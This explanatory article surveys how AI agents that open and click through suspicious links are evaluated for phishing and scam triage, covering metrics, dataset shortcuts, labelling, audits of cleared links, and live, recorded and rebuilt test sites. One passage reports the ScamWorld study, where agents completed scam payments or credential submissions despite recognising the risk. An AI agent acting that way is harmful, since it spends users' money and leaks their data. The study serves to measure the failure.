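# Evaluating AI agents that browse live websites for security triage

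## What web triage agents do and what they are compared with

Web triage agents are AI systems that open a suspicious link in a browser, click through the site, and judge whether it is malicious. Security teams use them against phishing sites, which usually imitate a trusted service to steal passwords or card numbers, and against other scams, such as fake shops and investment platforms. Each agent is built around a large language model, often one that can also interpret images, connected to a browser and sometimes to a search engine or a store of earlier cases. Developers report that these agents catch far more malicious sites than earlier detectors, which mostly judge a page from a single capture. It is hard to establish whether the clicking produces that gain, because the agents also differ from earlier detectors in almost every other way.

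### The job of triage

Triage means deciding which suspicious items are malicious and need action. Suspicious links come from employees who report an email, from mail filters, and from automatic classifiers that returned an uncertain result. A web triage agent handles only the part of the investigation that requires opening the link. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for language agents that investigate security alerts, sets out a 19-step workflow for phishing alerts from an email gateway. The investigator looks up who received the message and what else reached that person in the two days before and after. The investigator later profiles the sender, checks the sender's domain and every link against threat feeds, and searches the past week for other recipients.

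Analysts triage sites quickly. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) compared their scam-investigating agent with two experienced coders. They gave the coders at most 120 seconds per site, the same limit as the agent, to imitate the first look that decides whether a fuller investigation is worthwhile. A missed phishing site goes on collecting passwords, and a false alarm can lead a team to block a legitimate business.

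### One link, followed through

A single look at a page may not be enough to tell that it is malicious. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake voicemail page that announces a new message and offers a prompt, "Tap Here To Listen". The page itself doesn't ask for a password, but tapping the prompt leads to a login form that steals whatever the visitor enters.

A snapshot is one capture of a landing page (its address, HTML and screenshot) made without interacting with it. Automated captures can hold more. For example, the collection pipeline of *PhiShark2026* (2026), a phishing dataset, also stores redirects, outgoing links, DNS records, the site's certificate and the registration data of its domain. This extra data might reveal a suspicious domain, but the capture still lacks the login form, which appears only after someone taps the prompt. A static baseline is any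 system that gives its verdict from a snapshot alone, and the snapshot of the voicemail page shows a harmless notice.

The prompt is a gate, a step that a visitor must pass before the malicious content appears. Other gates in the TraceScope paper include an arithmetic puzzle and a support chat that requests a Brazilian identity number only after several turns. Cloaking is a different defence: the attacker's server guesses who is visiting, from the network address or the browser's technical fingerprint, and sends suspected scanners harmless content. A cloaked version of the voicemail page might give a scanner a notice whose prompt leads nowhere. Clicking gets past a simple gate. Against cloaking it achieves nothing unless the browser also passes for a victim's, so a test that lumps the two together cannot tell good clicking from good disguise. (CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated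 visitors, do a bit of both.)

TraceScope splits the work between two models, a collector and an adjudicator. The collector operates the browser. It has an invented name, password and payment card, and instructions to act like an ordinary user, so it taps the prompt and reaches the form. This is interactive collection, which means gathering evidence by clicking, typing, scrolling and following links before any verdict. Software stores the actions, pages seen, screenshots and network traffic as a trace. The adjudicator reads the trace, without touching the live site, and gives the verdict. It works through a checklist drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and must cite a stored item for each finding. In many other agents, one model both collects the evidence and gives the verdict.

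Zhang and colleagues chose the voicemail page as a success story. It shows how interaction can help, and leaves open how often it does.

A collector should type its invented password into the form, because where the password is sent is evidence, but in a related group of tests the same act counts as failure. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites on local servers and gave agents everyday errands on them, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. An agent counted as deceived if it completed the harmful final step, such as making a payment or submitting credentials. Across six language models, the deception rate ranged from 11% to 35%. When asked whether each site was legitimate, the same agents identified 97% of the scams.

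The instructions differed between the two experiments, so Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the agents recognised the same risks at the moment of paying. Still, in 45% of the episodes in which the agent was deceived, it had mentioned a risk specific to the site before going ahead. Triage tests an agent's judgement of a site, which evidently does not guarantee safe conduct on it, so scores on the two kinds of test are not interchangeable.

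### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Evaluators sort verdicts into a confusion matrix, a table that compares each site's true status with the system's answer. If 100 of the 1,000 links in a test are malicious, the prevalence, or share of malicious links, is 10%.

| | Flagged as malicious | Cleared as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sites | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
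| Harmless sites | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

The usual measures follow from the four inner cells:

- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 0.64.
- Recall, the share of malicious sites flagged: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- Benign recall, the share of harmless sites cleared: TN / (TN + FP) = 855 / 900 = 0.95.
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless sites flagged: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 0.05, which is always one minus benign recall.
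- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.71.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% here, but a system that cleared every link without looking would reach 90%. *FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of text messages and the pages they link to, reports scores for two systems that always give the same answer alongside those of the real agents. On its 332 fraudulent and 367 benign cases, always answering "fraud" gives 47.5% accuracy and always answering "benign" gives 52.5%. The paper also treats benign recall as a central measure, because many of its legitimate pages are hard benign cases, meaning that they have features common in scams, such as a login form, a payment field or a verification step.

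F1 does not count true negatives, and precision changes with prevalence even when the system stays the same. With 500 malicious and 500 harmless links, and the same recall and false-positive rate as above, precision would rise from 0.64 to 0.94. The matrix also has no cell for access failures, which are runs in which the system never received the page because it was dead, blocked or timed out. If an evaluator records these runs as "cleared", the detector's recall falls even though it had no page to assess.

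### From logo matching to agents

Work in this area published before 2025 is now outdated, though several of the older systems are still used as baselines. Older detectors are phishing classifiers that predate the agents. The best known compare the site a page appears to be with its actual web address.

*Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses one vision model to find the logo in a screenshot and another to match it against stored logos of well-known brands. If the logo is PayPal's but the web address is not, the system flags the page. Because it looks for this mismatch, it needs no phishing examples for training. It can wrongly flag harmless pages that show a famous logo for an ordinary reason, such as a Facebook login button.

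*Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore added the condition that the page must also ask for credentials. Its detector, PhishIntention, extracts the page's layout, matches the logo, and classifies whether the page requests a login. If it does not, PhishIntention clicks the buttons and links most likely to lead to a login page and repeats the analysis there, down to a set depth. In a two-month field study, PhishIntention found 1,942 phishing pages with 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 with 1,033 false alarms. PhishIntention's precision was therefore about 0.93, compared with 0.67 for Phishpedia, though it found about 6% fewer phishing pages.

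PhishIntention is an older detector, but like newer agents, it has a stage that clicks on web pages. Zhang and colleagues use it as a snapshot baseline and describe its inputs as the URL, the landing page's HTML and a screenshot. Anyone repeating that comparison should check whether the clicking stage ran.

In the same 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues classified 29,496 pages from the collection behind Phishpedia. Of these, 86.1% requested credentials directly, 11.2% linked to a page that did, and 2.4% required a more awkward step, such as scanning a QR code or solving a CAPTCHA. Interaction could therefore have uncovered a hidden request on roughly one page in seven. Attackers have had years to adapt since then, and the share in a current triage queue may be quite different.

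A list of brands is never complete. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented DynaPhish in *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection*. It adds brands to its list as it runs and also interacts with pages to look for behaviour typical of phishing. PhishLLM, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, uses no list. Software describes the logo in words ("a white letter t on a pink background"), a language model names the matching domain (t-mobile.com), and an image search checks the answer. A language model then decides from the page's text whether the page asks for credentials. If it finds no such request, a vision-language model picks elements to click. PhishLLM also checks whether Google has indexed the site's domain and, outside known web-hosting services, treats an indexed domain as legitimate,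 so this lookup can determine the verdict regardless of the page's content. Zhang and colleagues cite the PhishLLM paper for the baseline they call PhishVLM.

In *PhishDecloaker*, presented at the same 2024 conference, Teoh, Lin and colleagues built a system that uses vision models to solve CAPTCHAs. In a 30-day field study, it found 7.6% more phishing sites that CAPTCHAs had hidden.

PhishIntention and PhishLLM follow a fixed order of steps, whereas an agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) gives a language model nine tools, including text extraction, web search, Reddit search and domain registration lookup, and lets it take up to ten actions per link. The agent can follow links but does not work through a site's forms and menus. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a memory of past investigations.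 If enough stored cases resemble the new page, the agent returns their majority verdict and skips the full investigation. ReDence can fill in forms as well as search the web. On a fake backpack giveaway, it completed a four-question survey, played a gift-box game and entered a false shipping address before the site asked for a credit card.

### What changes along with the clicking

When researchers compare a new agent with an older detector, they are comparing two whole systems, each with many components and settings, as the TraceScope study shows. In the table below, the models and budget in the TraceScope column come from the deployment whose costs the paper reports.

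| | Older detectors as tested | TraceScope |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vision models for logos and layout; a language model in PhishVLM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as collector, Grok 4.1 Fast as adjudicator |
| Browser | Headless Selenium, an automated browser that sites can recognise | A full desktop browser session |
| Pages seen | The landing page | Whatever the collector reaches |
| Evidence | Address, HTML, one screenshot | Video, screenshots, network traffic, stored page files |
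| Target | Imitation of a brand, with a request for credentials in PhishIntention and PhishVLM | A checklist of attack techniques |
| Budget | Analysis of one capture | Up to 60 seconds of browsing, and about $0.24 for the median link |

Any row could raise recall by itself. A recent language model might flag the voicemail notice from the snapshot alone, because the wording is generic and the address doesn't belong to a known phone company. In that case, the click would give the analyst more evidence but wouldn't change the verdict. The target also matters. Zhang and colleagues include a Google Forms page that asks for Social Security numbers for an invented benefit programme. It doesn't impersonate a third-party brand, so a logo matcher misses it by design, however many pages it visits.

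The agents also differ in their access to outside information. TraceScope's adjudicator works from the stored trace and whatever its model learned in training. ScamFerret, MemoPhishAgent and ReDence can search the web, where somebody may already have reported the site as a scam. Looking up the answer this way is useful in practice, but an evaluator learns little from it about the value of clicking.

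Comparisons between two agents have the same problem. Unlike ScamFerret, ReDence can operate forms, but it also uses models that Kaur and colleagues trained on 1,746 earlier investigations, and it stops after 120 seconds, whereas ScamFerret may take 600. The underlying model alone can change the score substantially. ScamFerret's F1 on the same sites rose from 0.71 with Llama-3.3-70B to 0.82 with GPT-4.1. Part of that gain came from completing more investigations, as ScamFerret failed to complete 239 with Llama and 115 with GPT-4.1.

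## Choosing the sites and deciding which are malicious

Every comparison also depends on the sites in the test. An evaluator has to choose a sample of malicious and harmless links, then give each one a label that verdicts are scored against. Either step can favour one kind of system.

### Report feeds and analysts' queues

Most researchers take malicious sites from report feeds, which are continually updated lists of phishing addresses. Volunteers submit and vote on the entries in PhishTank, while OpenPhish finds its entries automatically. Harmless sites usually come from Tranco, a research-oriented ranking of popular domains, or from the discontinued Alexa ranking. *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) uses data from all four and notes that most phishing research relies on similar sources.

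A feed saves work because somebody has already recognised each site as phishing, but it leaves out the sites that nobody recognised. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected phishing pages over 17 months, mainly from PhishTank and two industry feeds. They warn that the pages they failed to capture may also be harder to detect. Sites that hide from scanners are probably rarer in such a collection than on the web, so testing on it may understate the benefit of giving an agent a browser that looks like an ordinary user's. An agent can also look up the answer more easily when the feed is public.

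The mix of tactics in the test set also matters. TraceScope's malicious test sites came from PhishTank, and Zhang and colleagues sorted 118 of the 241 by tactic. Of those, 76 imitated a brand in the familiar way, and only 14, about one in eight, required interaction (a challenge, a chat or a series of clicks) before they showed anything malicious.

Zhang and colleagues also processed 111 links submitted during a real deployment. Of the 71 that were still live, 18 blocked a standard automated browser but opened normally for a person. In the feed test, a filter had removed every link that returned an error, so the comparison may have excluded sites like these 18.

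Zhang and colleagues liken the feed test to a triage queue because 34% of its links were phishing. But its harmless links differ from those in a real queue, which reach an analyst because an employee or a filter found them suspicious. Examples include a survey from an outside payroll firm or a delivery notice with a shortened address. The researchers crawled their harmless pages from inside popular domains, which is better than using only home pages but still yields few links that anyone would have reported.

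SocPhish, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built to test MemoPhishAgent, comes closer to what users encounter. They searched five social media platforms for suspicious posts over the six months ending in May 2025 and collected 2,765 links, of which 516 (19%) were phishing. Nearly half came from Instagram and only 41 from Reddit. A company's queue of reported emails would also differ from this dataset, and the only sure way to represent that queue is to sample it at random, including the links that fail to load.

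### Harmless sites that look suspicious

When malicious sites come from a feed and harmless ones from a popularity list, the two groups differ in ways unrelated to fraud. A system can use such a difference as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the test set but not in practice.

One of Chen and colleagues' test sets, TR-OP, pairs 5,000 OpenPhish links with 5,000 domains from Tranco's top 50,000. URLTran, a classifier that reads only the text of the address, reached 98% accuracy on it, while MemoPhishAgent reached 93%. A test that can nearly be solved from addresses alone cannot show much about the value of opening the pages. On SocPhish, where many links use shorteners or shared platforms such as Google Sites, URLTran's recall fell from 0.98 to 0.80. However, URLTran may not have been tested on the full SocPhish set, because its reported recall, precision and accuracy there are consistent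 only if about 61% of the tested links were phishing.

Agents can also use domain age as a shortcut. The harmless sites in *PhiShark2026* came from a list of highly ranked domains. Among independently registered sites with a known creation date, 91.5% of the harmless domains were over five years old, while 21% of the phishing domains were at most a week old. Its creators acknowledge that their choice of harmless sites may explain part of this gap. The gap would help an agent that looks up registration dates, as ScamFerret does, and it would also help PhishLLM, which trusts most domains that Google has indexed. Neither would have the same advantage in a queue with many sites from new small businesses.

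The way sites are sampled can even reverse a cue. Phishing addresses in PhiShark2026 are longer than harmless ones, with medians of 37 and 27 characters for independently registered sites. In PhreshPhish they are shorter, at 39 characters against 55, probably because Dalton and colleagues took harmless pages from the browsing records of over six million users of a security product. People often visit pages deep inside a site, which have longer addresses. The team also removed query strings, the part of an address after a question mark, from the harmless links only, to protect users' privacy. As a result, a question mark in an address is a sign of phishing in this dataset, but only because of how the harmless links were edited.

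The same problem affects tests on email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) used 2,000 synthetic emails, and the sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Agents told to rely on that match raised very few false alarms on the benchmark, but many more on legitimate emails that linked to other domains.

Hard benign cases make these shortcuts less useful. For FraudSMSWalker, Zhou and colleagues searched for harmless pages in the same settings as fraudulent ones, such as banking, parcel delivery and government services. They label a case as fraud only if the message and the page together support a deception, for example by collecting a payment that the message's stated purpose does not explain. A login form, payment box or verification field is not enough by itself.

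FraudSMSWalker tested nine agents on the live versions of these pages, with the addresses hidden, and they cleared only 13% to 30% of the harmless cases. TraceScope's published precision and recall imply that it cleared about 97% of its pages from popular domains. The systems and conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, and some of the nine agents' false alarms came from pages that failed to load. Even so, clearing most pages from popular sites is weak evidence that an agent will also clear legitimate payment pages.

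Evaluators can also match the malicious and harmless sites on a feature known to be a shortcut for guessing the label, such as the type of hosting. About 45% of the phishing scans in PhiShark2026 show pages on free hosting services, where many unrelated people publish under one provider's domain. PhiShark2026 includes harmless pages from the same kinds of provider, in roughly similar proportions, so that the host alone would not reveal the label.

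Difficult malicious sites need to be chosen with equal care. To make their benchmark more demanding, Dalton and colleagues trained several static classifiers and discarded some of the phishing pages that those classifiers identified with high confidence. This is reasonable for comparing future classifiers with one another, but it would put a static baseline at a disadvantage against an agent, because it removes some of the pages that are easiest for the baseline and keeps those that are easiest for the agent. It is safer to define a difficult site by its features, such as a gate or a missing logo, and to fix that definition before running any system.

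### Near-copies from one campaign

Criminals often build phishing sites from ready-made kits that they can deploy at many addresses, so a feed may contain many nearly identical sites. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) reported that a large share of the phishing screenshots in an earlier dataset built from PhishTank were duplicates. In PhiShark2026, 50.6% of the screenshots from independently registered phishing sites had an exact copy elsewhere in the collection, compared with 8.9% for harmless sites. Only 3.9% of the phishing HTML files had an exact copy, so an evaluator who removes duplicates by comparing HTML will miss most of the duplicate screenshots.

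If 40 of the 100 malicious sites in a test come from one kit and share a gate, a collector that can pass that gate gains up to 40 percentage points of recall from a single skill. Repeated scans of the same domain can also create false patterns. In PhiShark2026, pages built with React, a common programming tool, seemed to be 7.2 percentage points more common among phishing scans than among harmless ones. When each domain had equal weight, React was 2.2 points more common among the harmless sites.

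Copies of a page cause leakage when a detector trains on one and is tested on another, which is likely with a random split. Dalton and colleagues instead put the earlier pages in the training set and the later ones in the test set, then removed any test page whose HTML was too similar to a training page. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) groups screenshots by template and keeps each group entirely on one side of the split. When Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected 600 websites to rebuild on local servers for *RiskChainBench*, they took at most eight from any one family of hosts to limit repetition. The final set covers 339 families.

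Grouping sites by screenshot requires some judgement, since unrelated sites can show the same blank page or standard error message. PhiShark2026 gives stronger candidate groups by requiring the same screenshot and the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, on at least two domains. About 33% of the eligible phishing scans and 2% of the harmless ones met this condition. A person still has to check whether the matching sites belong to one campaign.

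An agent with a memory can benefit from copies without training. MemoPhishAgent's recall on SocPhish was 0.91 with its memory and 0.64 without it. Campaigns recur in real queues, so the benefit may well carry over to practice, but part of it comes from recognising familiar scams. Evaluators can separate this ability from detecting new ones by reporting recall per site, recall per campaign, and recall on the first site the agent sees from each campaign.

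### When the label was made, and by whom

A label describes a page at a particular moment. When Dalton and colleagues applied automatic filters and about an hour of manual inspection to two earlier datasets, they rejected 65.5% of the phishing samples in one and 43.8% in the other. Many of the rejected pages had titles such as "404 Not Found". A detector that classified these pages as harmless would be correct but scored as wrong, and a classifier trained on them could learn that error pages are phishing. Fewer than 1% of the PhreshPhish phishing samples failed the same check, although that dataset had already been cleaned.

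Each label needs a timestamp and a stored copy of what the labeller saw. The evaluator can compare these with the record of each system's visit to see whether the page changed in between. If it did, the evaluator must relabel or exclude the page.

The source of the label must also be independent of the systems under test. PhiShark2026 includes a site as harmless only if neither Google's Web Risk service nor the creators' own URL-analysis platform flagged it. This removes obvious labeling mistakes, though the creators note that it doesn't prove a site harmless. But either service, if tested on this dataset with its verdicts unchanged, would produce no false alarms, because any harmless site it flagged was excluded. An agent that consults Web Risk would have the same advantage.

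Labellers also need at least as much evidence as the best-equipped system. A labeller who saw only a snapshot of the fake voicemail page might call it harmless. If an agent tapped the prompt, found the password form and flagged the page, its correct verdict would then be counted as a false positive.

For SocPhish, a third-party security service checked each link first. Three annotators, each with more than a year of experience in phishing analysis, then reviewed the links independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They labelled a link phishing if it imitated a known brand, tried to collect credentials, or redirected deceptively to a known malicious or brand-imitating site. A fake shop that imitates no brand and asks only for a card payment might not fit this definition, so SocPhish tests phishing detection more than scam detection in general. Chen and colleagues argue that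 the labels are independent of MemoPhishAgent because the service relies on outside monitoring and abuse reports. They give no agreement rate, but say that most disagreements concerned promotional and shopping pages on shared platforms that borrowed a brand's look.

Zhou and colleagues checked their labels with an audit of 140 randomly chosen message-and-page pairs, spread across both labels, both languages and all ten types of service. Two annotators agreed on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.92. The formula is

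κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two labels of roughly equal frequency, chance agreement is about 0.5, so chance-corrected agreement is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92. After discussion, the annotators' labels matched the released ones in 98% of cases, and 2% of cases remained ambiguous or disputed. These figures are good, but the annotators also had access to private audit notes. If the notes pointed towards the original label, they would have raised both kinds of agreement.

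### A label for insufficient evidence

Some sites do not reveal enough for even a careful person to reach a sound verdict. RiskChainBench therefore has three labels: violation, non-violation and insufficient evidence. Violations include fraud, gambling, pornography and illicit trade, so the benchmark covers more than phishing.

Two of four trained annotators judged each site independently. If they disagreed, or if either chose "insufficient evidence", a third annotator reviewed the site without seeing the earlier judgements, and a coordinator decided any sites that were still unresolved. The first two annotators agreed on the decision for 82.5% of sites. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66. The first two annotators decided 460 sites, a majority including the third annotator decided 120, and the coordinator decided 20.

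| | SocPhish | FraudSMSWalker | RiskChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Link from social media | Text message and its page | Website rebuilt locally |
| Malicious or violating | 516 | 332 | 394 |
| Harmless or non-violating | 2,249 | 367 | 181 |
| Insufficient evidence | No such label | No such label | 25 |
| Agreement between people | Not reported | 96% in an audit of 140 cases | 82.5% at first pass, all 600 sites |

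The lower agreement in RiskChainBench does not mean that its labels are worse, because its annotators had three options and a wider range of offences to consider. The figure also covers every site before anyone resolved a dispute. The record of disputes is useful, since an agent that errs mainly on the 140 sites where the first pair's judgement did not stand has a different problem from one that errs mainly on the other 460.

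With only two labels, an evaluator has to force the 25 undecidable sites into one group or the other, and an agent then gains or loses those points largely by luck. The third label lets the evaluator measure how often an agent says the evidence is insufficient on sites that people couldn't judge either, and how often it declines to decide on sites that people could judge. Both rates matter in triage, where an undecided link normally goes to an analyst. Twenty-five sites are too few to estimate the first rate precisely, because each one changes it by four percentage points.

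Allowing the answer "insufficient evidence" also helps measure what interaction contributes. Given only the snapshot of the voicemail page, a cautious static baseline might give that answer, while a careless one would label the page benign. A two-label test with no abstention cannot distinguish between them. If the same model answers "insufficient evidence" before the click and "malicious" after it, the evaluator can count that as a case where interaction resolved the uncertainty.

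Liu and colleagues keep this answer separate from failed runs. An agent that crashes, times out without a verdict or returns unreadable output is recorded as making no valid decision and scores zero for that site. Otherwise an unreliable agent could earn credit for caution. Under this strict scoring, the best of the ten models tested reached 62.8% accuracy, less than the 65.7% that always answering "violation" would give on these labels.

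### Finding the malicious links that a system cleared

Deployed agents see many more links than any research dataset contains, but those links usually lack complete labels. Chen and colleagues report that MemoPhishAgent processes about 60,000 high-risk links a week in production, and that an outside service checks the verdict when it flags a link. They describe no such check for the links it clears.

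This causes verification bias, which occurs when a system's own verdict determines which cases are checked. The checked links are enough to calculate precision, the share of alarms that were correct, but not recall, because they include no false negatives. Chen and colleagues' abstract mentions a recall of 91.44% alongside the production deployment, but that figure comes from SocPhish, where every link had a label.

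Suppose that in one week the agent flags 6,000 of 60,000 links and the outside service confirms that 5,400 of those are malicious. If 540 of the 54,000 cleared links were also malicious, recall would be 5,400 / 5,940, or 91%. If 5,400 of them were malicious, recall would be 50%. The outside service's results would be the same in both cases because it checks only the 6,000 flagged links.

A random audit of cleared links can distinguish the two. The evaluator draws a sample from everything the agent cleared, has people label it by the same standard as the flagged links, and scales up the share that turns out to be malicious:

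estimated recall = confirmed malicious / (confirmed malicious + cleared links × malicious share of the audit sample).

If an audit of 1,000 cleared links found 10 malicious ones, the estimated number of missed links would be 540 and the estimated recall would be 91%. The 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 85% to 95%, which is wide but well above 50%.

The annotators should not know the agent's verdict, so the evaluator should mix flagged links with the others in the sample. They also need to interact with the pages directly, soon after the agent's visit, before phishing pages disappear. If they read only the agent's trace, they will repeat its mistake whenever it failed to get past a gate.

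Malicious links may be so rare among the cleared ones that a simple random sample finds almost none. The evaluator can then sample more heavily where misses seem likely, such as among links that another detector flagged, and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every cleared link must have some chance of selection, because the audit can't find misses among links it never samples. For MemoPhishAgent, the evaluator should treat links cleared from memory as a separate group. The agent stores its own verdicts, so if it wrongly clears the first few sites of a campaign, it may go on clearing the later copies.

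## Live pages, recordings and rebuilt sites

Once the sites are labeled, the evaluator must decide which version each system will open. It can be the live site at its real address, a recording of what a browser received and displayed during an earlier visit, or a local rebuild, which is an interactive copy on the evaluator's own server.

When an agent visits the fake voicemail page live and taps "Tap Here To Listen", the attacker's server sends the login form. On a recording, the tap usually works only if somebody also tapped the prompt while making the recording. On a rebuilt site, the tap leads to whatever page the builder put there.

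| | Live site | Recording | Rebuilt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest, because the attacker's own server responds | High for the pages visited | Depends on what the builder kept, replaced or added |
| Repeatability | Low, because the site can change between visits | High, because the stored files stay the same | High, because the site resets between runs |
| Safety | Contact with criminals, malware and real businesses | No further contact, but the files may hold malicious code or victims' data | No contact, and payments and accounts are imitations |
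| What it can show about interaction | Whether an agent gets past real gates and cloaking | What the evidence from one visit supports | Whether an agent can work through steps that the builder provided |

### The live site

Cloaking is hard to test without the live site, because only the live site includes the attacker's server. TraceScope's browser, for example, runs without a physical graphics card. Zhang and colleagues found that websites can read the name of the software substitute, SwiftShader, where an ordinary laptop would report an Apple or Nvidia chip. A phishing site that checks for this can send the agent harmless content. A recording of that visit would preserve only the harmless content, and a rebuilt site doesn't check its visitors unless the builder adds one.

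Tests on live pages are hard to repeat, even on ordinary websites. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues tested whether agents could change security and privacy settings on 28 live sites. If an agent turns off marketing cookies in one run, they are already off when the next run starts. The websites' servers store many of these settings, so the researchers wrote a browser extension that restores the same starting state for every run.

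A triage evaluator can't do this on a phishing site, because the attacker controls the server. The server may record a visitor's network address and respond differently the next time. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers watch for repeated test passwords, which would expose researchers. If two agents type the same invented password, the server may show the later one a different site. Giving each agent its own invented identity reduces this risk.

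TraceScope limits the danger to the evaluator by using invented personal details and discarding the browser after each visit. Its instructions also forbid the collector to upload files or let a site open another application. These precautions give less protection to the harmless sites in a test, because an agent that fills in every payment form may send a legitimate shop a fake order.

Hard benign cases make this worse, since many of them contain such forms. The evaluator could forbid the final submission, but the rule would have to cover every site, because applying it only to harmless sites would reveal the label. The agent would then be unable to see where the password goes, which is one of its best pieces of evidence on malicious sites.

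### Actions that nobody recorded

A web page combines code that runs in the visitor's browser with replies from a server. An ordinary recording stores the code and the replies to whatever the browser requested during the recorded visit. The stored code can run again when someone opens the recording, so menus and date pickers may still work. A click that requests something new fails because the recording doesn't contain the server's reply.

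Suppose a recording tool loaded the voicemail page and left without tapping the prompt. An agent that taps it in the recording will normally get an error, and nobody can tell from the files whether a login form came next. The exception is a page whose code already contained the form and hid it until the tap. Steps that the server checks are even harder to capture. If the recorded visitor answered an arithmetic puzzle correctly, the recording has no response to a wrong answer. Similarly, a recorded support chat has replies only to the messages that the original visitor sent.

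Recordings can still be useful for testing agents when the actions are simple. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 29 real websites, saved as WARC files, a standard format for archived web traffic. Agents carried out short tasks on them, such as choosing a date or filling in a form field. Each run used a fresh copy, so actions in one run could not affect the next.

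The researchers report three limits:

- An interaction produces an error if nobody recorded it and the stored code can't reproduce it.
- Sites that use Cloudflare, a service that can screen out automated visitors, or that block robots in other ways often can't be archived at all.
- Some addresses contain a timestamp, a random number or a session identifier. The browser then asks for a slightly different address each time, and the stored reply no longer matches without special handling.

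The second limit is especially serious for phishing, because a collection of recordings tends to leave out sites that defend themselves against scanners.

The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has the same weakness. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on past versions of websites, judges the archive unsuitable for evaluating agents because an agent gets an error when it moves to a page or state the archive never captured. The archive also limits how quickly users can request pages, which rules out large tests without permission.

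A recording may behave differently even when the agent repeats the original actions. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. Page code can depend on the current time, random values or the computer's available resources, and browsers change. For example, before 2015, Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, loaded insecure scripts on secure pages. Later versions refuse, so an old page opened today may run without some of its code.

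These problems affect recordings played back from WARC files or from HAR, another common format for web traffic. Hantke and colleagues developed a format that also stores a detailed timeline of what the browser executed. In their tests, their recording tool matched baseline counts of browser events more closely than commonly used tools did. Such a recording captures one visit more faithfully, but it can't show the result of a click that wasn't made during that visit.

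Recorded evidence is useful even if it is never replayed. *PhiShark2026* contains raw evidence from 67,502 scans, 33,387 of phishing sites and 34,115 of harmless ones. Each scan covers one address at one time. Every scan has a screenshot, and 99% have the page's HTML. The dataset marks missing items as missing so that, for instance, a failed lookup of a domain's registration isn't mistaken for a finding about the domain.

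Researchers can use these files to test a new static baseline long after the sites have disappeared, or to extract features that the original team didn't consider, but not to find out what a click would have revealed. Only approved researchers can get the files, and they must agree not to run the stored phishing material again.

### How TraceScope records a visit

TraceScope explores the live site while it records, which reduces the number of missing actions. The adjudicator then works from a recording of a visit in which the collector has already tried to get past the gates.

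For each link, the software starts a new browser inside a container, an isolated environment that it deletes after the visit. The container runs a full desktop with a visible browser window, which makes the browser look more like an ordinary user's than one running without a window. If the session freezes or exceeds its time limit, a separate watchdog program shuts the whole session down, so a site that traps the browser in an endless loop can't disrupt the next visit.

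While the collector explores the site, other software makes three records in the background:

- A screen video, taken from the desktop's display instead of the page's code, so that it includes pop-up windows that the browser draws outside the page.
- A network log in HAR format, with the headers and contents of the traffic.
- An action log of clicks and typing, with screenshots that mark where each action took place.

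For the voicemail page, the video would show the notice and then the login form. The action log would show the tap and the invented password, and the network log would show which address received the password.

These records come from separate programs, so the software puts them on one clock that counts seconds from the first network connection. If the adjudicator queries an event at 15.2 seconds, it receives the video frame from that moment and the network requests made between 14.7 and 15.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose a window of half a second on either side so that the model would not connect a login box with an unrelated request made at another time.

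The half-second window after a click is a compromise, because a slow page might send a password after the window ends, while a busy page might send several unrelated requests within it. Timing alone therefore can't establish that a click caused a request. A request that contains the invented password is much stronger evidence.

The adjudicator reads only this stored bundle. It has tools to retrieve screenshots, saved page files and the network traffic for a chosen time, but none can open the site or change the record. For each attack technique on its checklist, the adjudicator answers "confirmed", "suspicious" or "not observed" and gives a confidence level.

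"Not observed" may mean that the site is harmless or that the collector missed the gate. If the collector never tapped the voicemail prompt, the adjudicator can't go back and tap it. At best, the adjudicator can notice the omission in the action log.

Separating the two models stops the adjudicator's questions from affecting the visit, but the collector's browser and behaviour still can, as the SwiftShader example shows. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the separation eliminates the observer effect, in which the act of scanning changes what a page shows.

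The stored bundle lets a new adjudicator judge the same visit after the site has vanished, and it lets researchers replay the visit as an experimental control. However, Zhang and colleagues released their code without the dataset, so other researchers can't use the original visits to check the published scores.

### RiskChainBench's resettable sites

A rebuilt site can respond to an action that no recorded visitor took, if its builder prepared a response. Liu and colleagues chose the 600 sites in RiskChainBench from a pool of 2,500 offline websites. They used an optimisation program to meet quotas for language, visible topic and type of presentation, and to control how much interaction the sites required. The benchmark therefore tests ability on a varied set of sites, and its mix doesn't indicate how common each kind of site is on the web.

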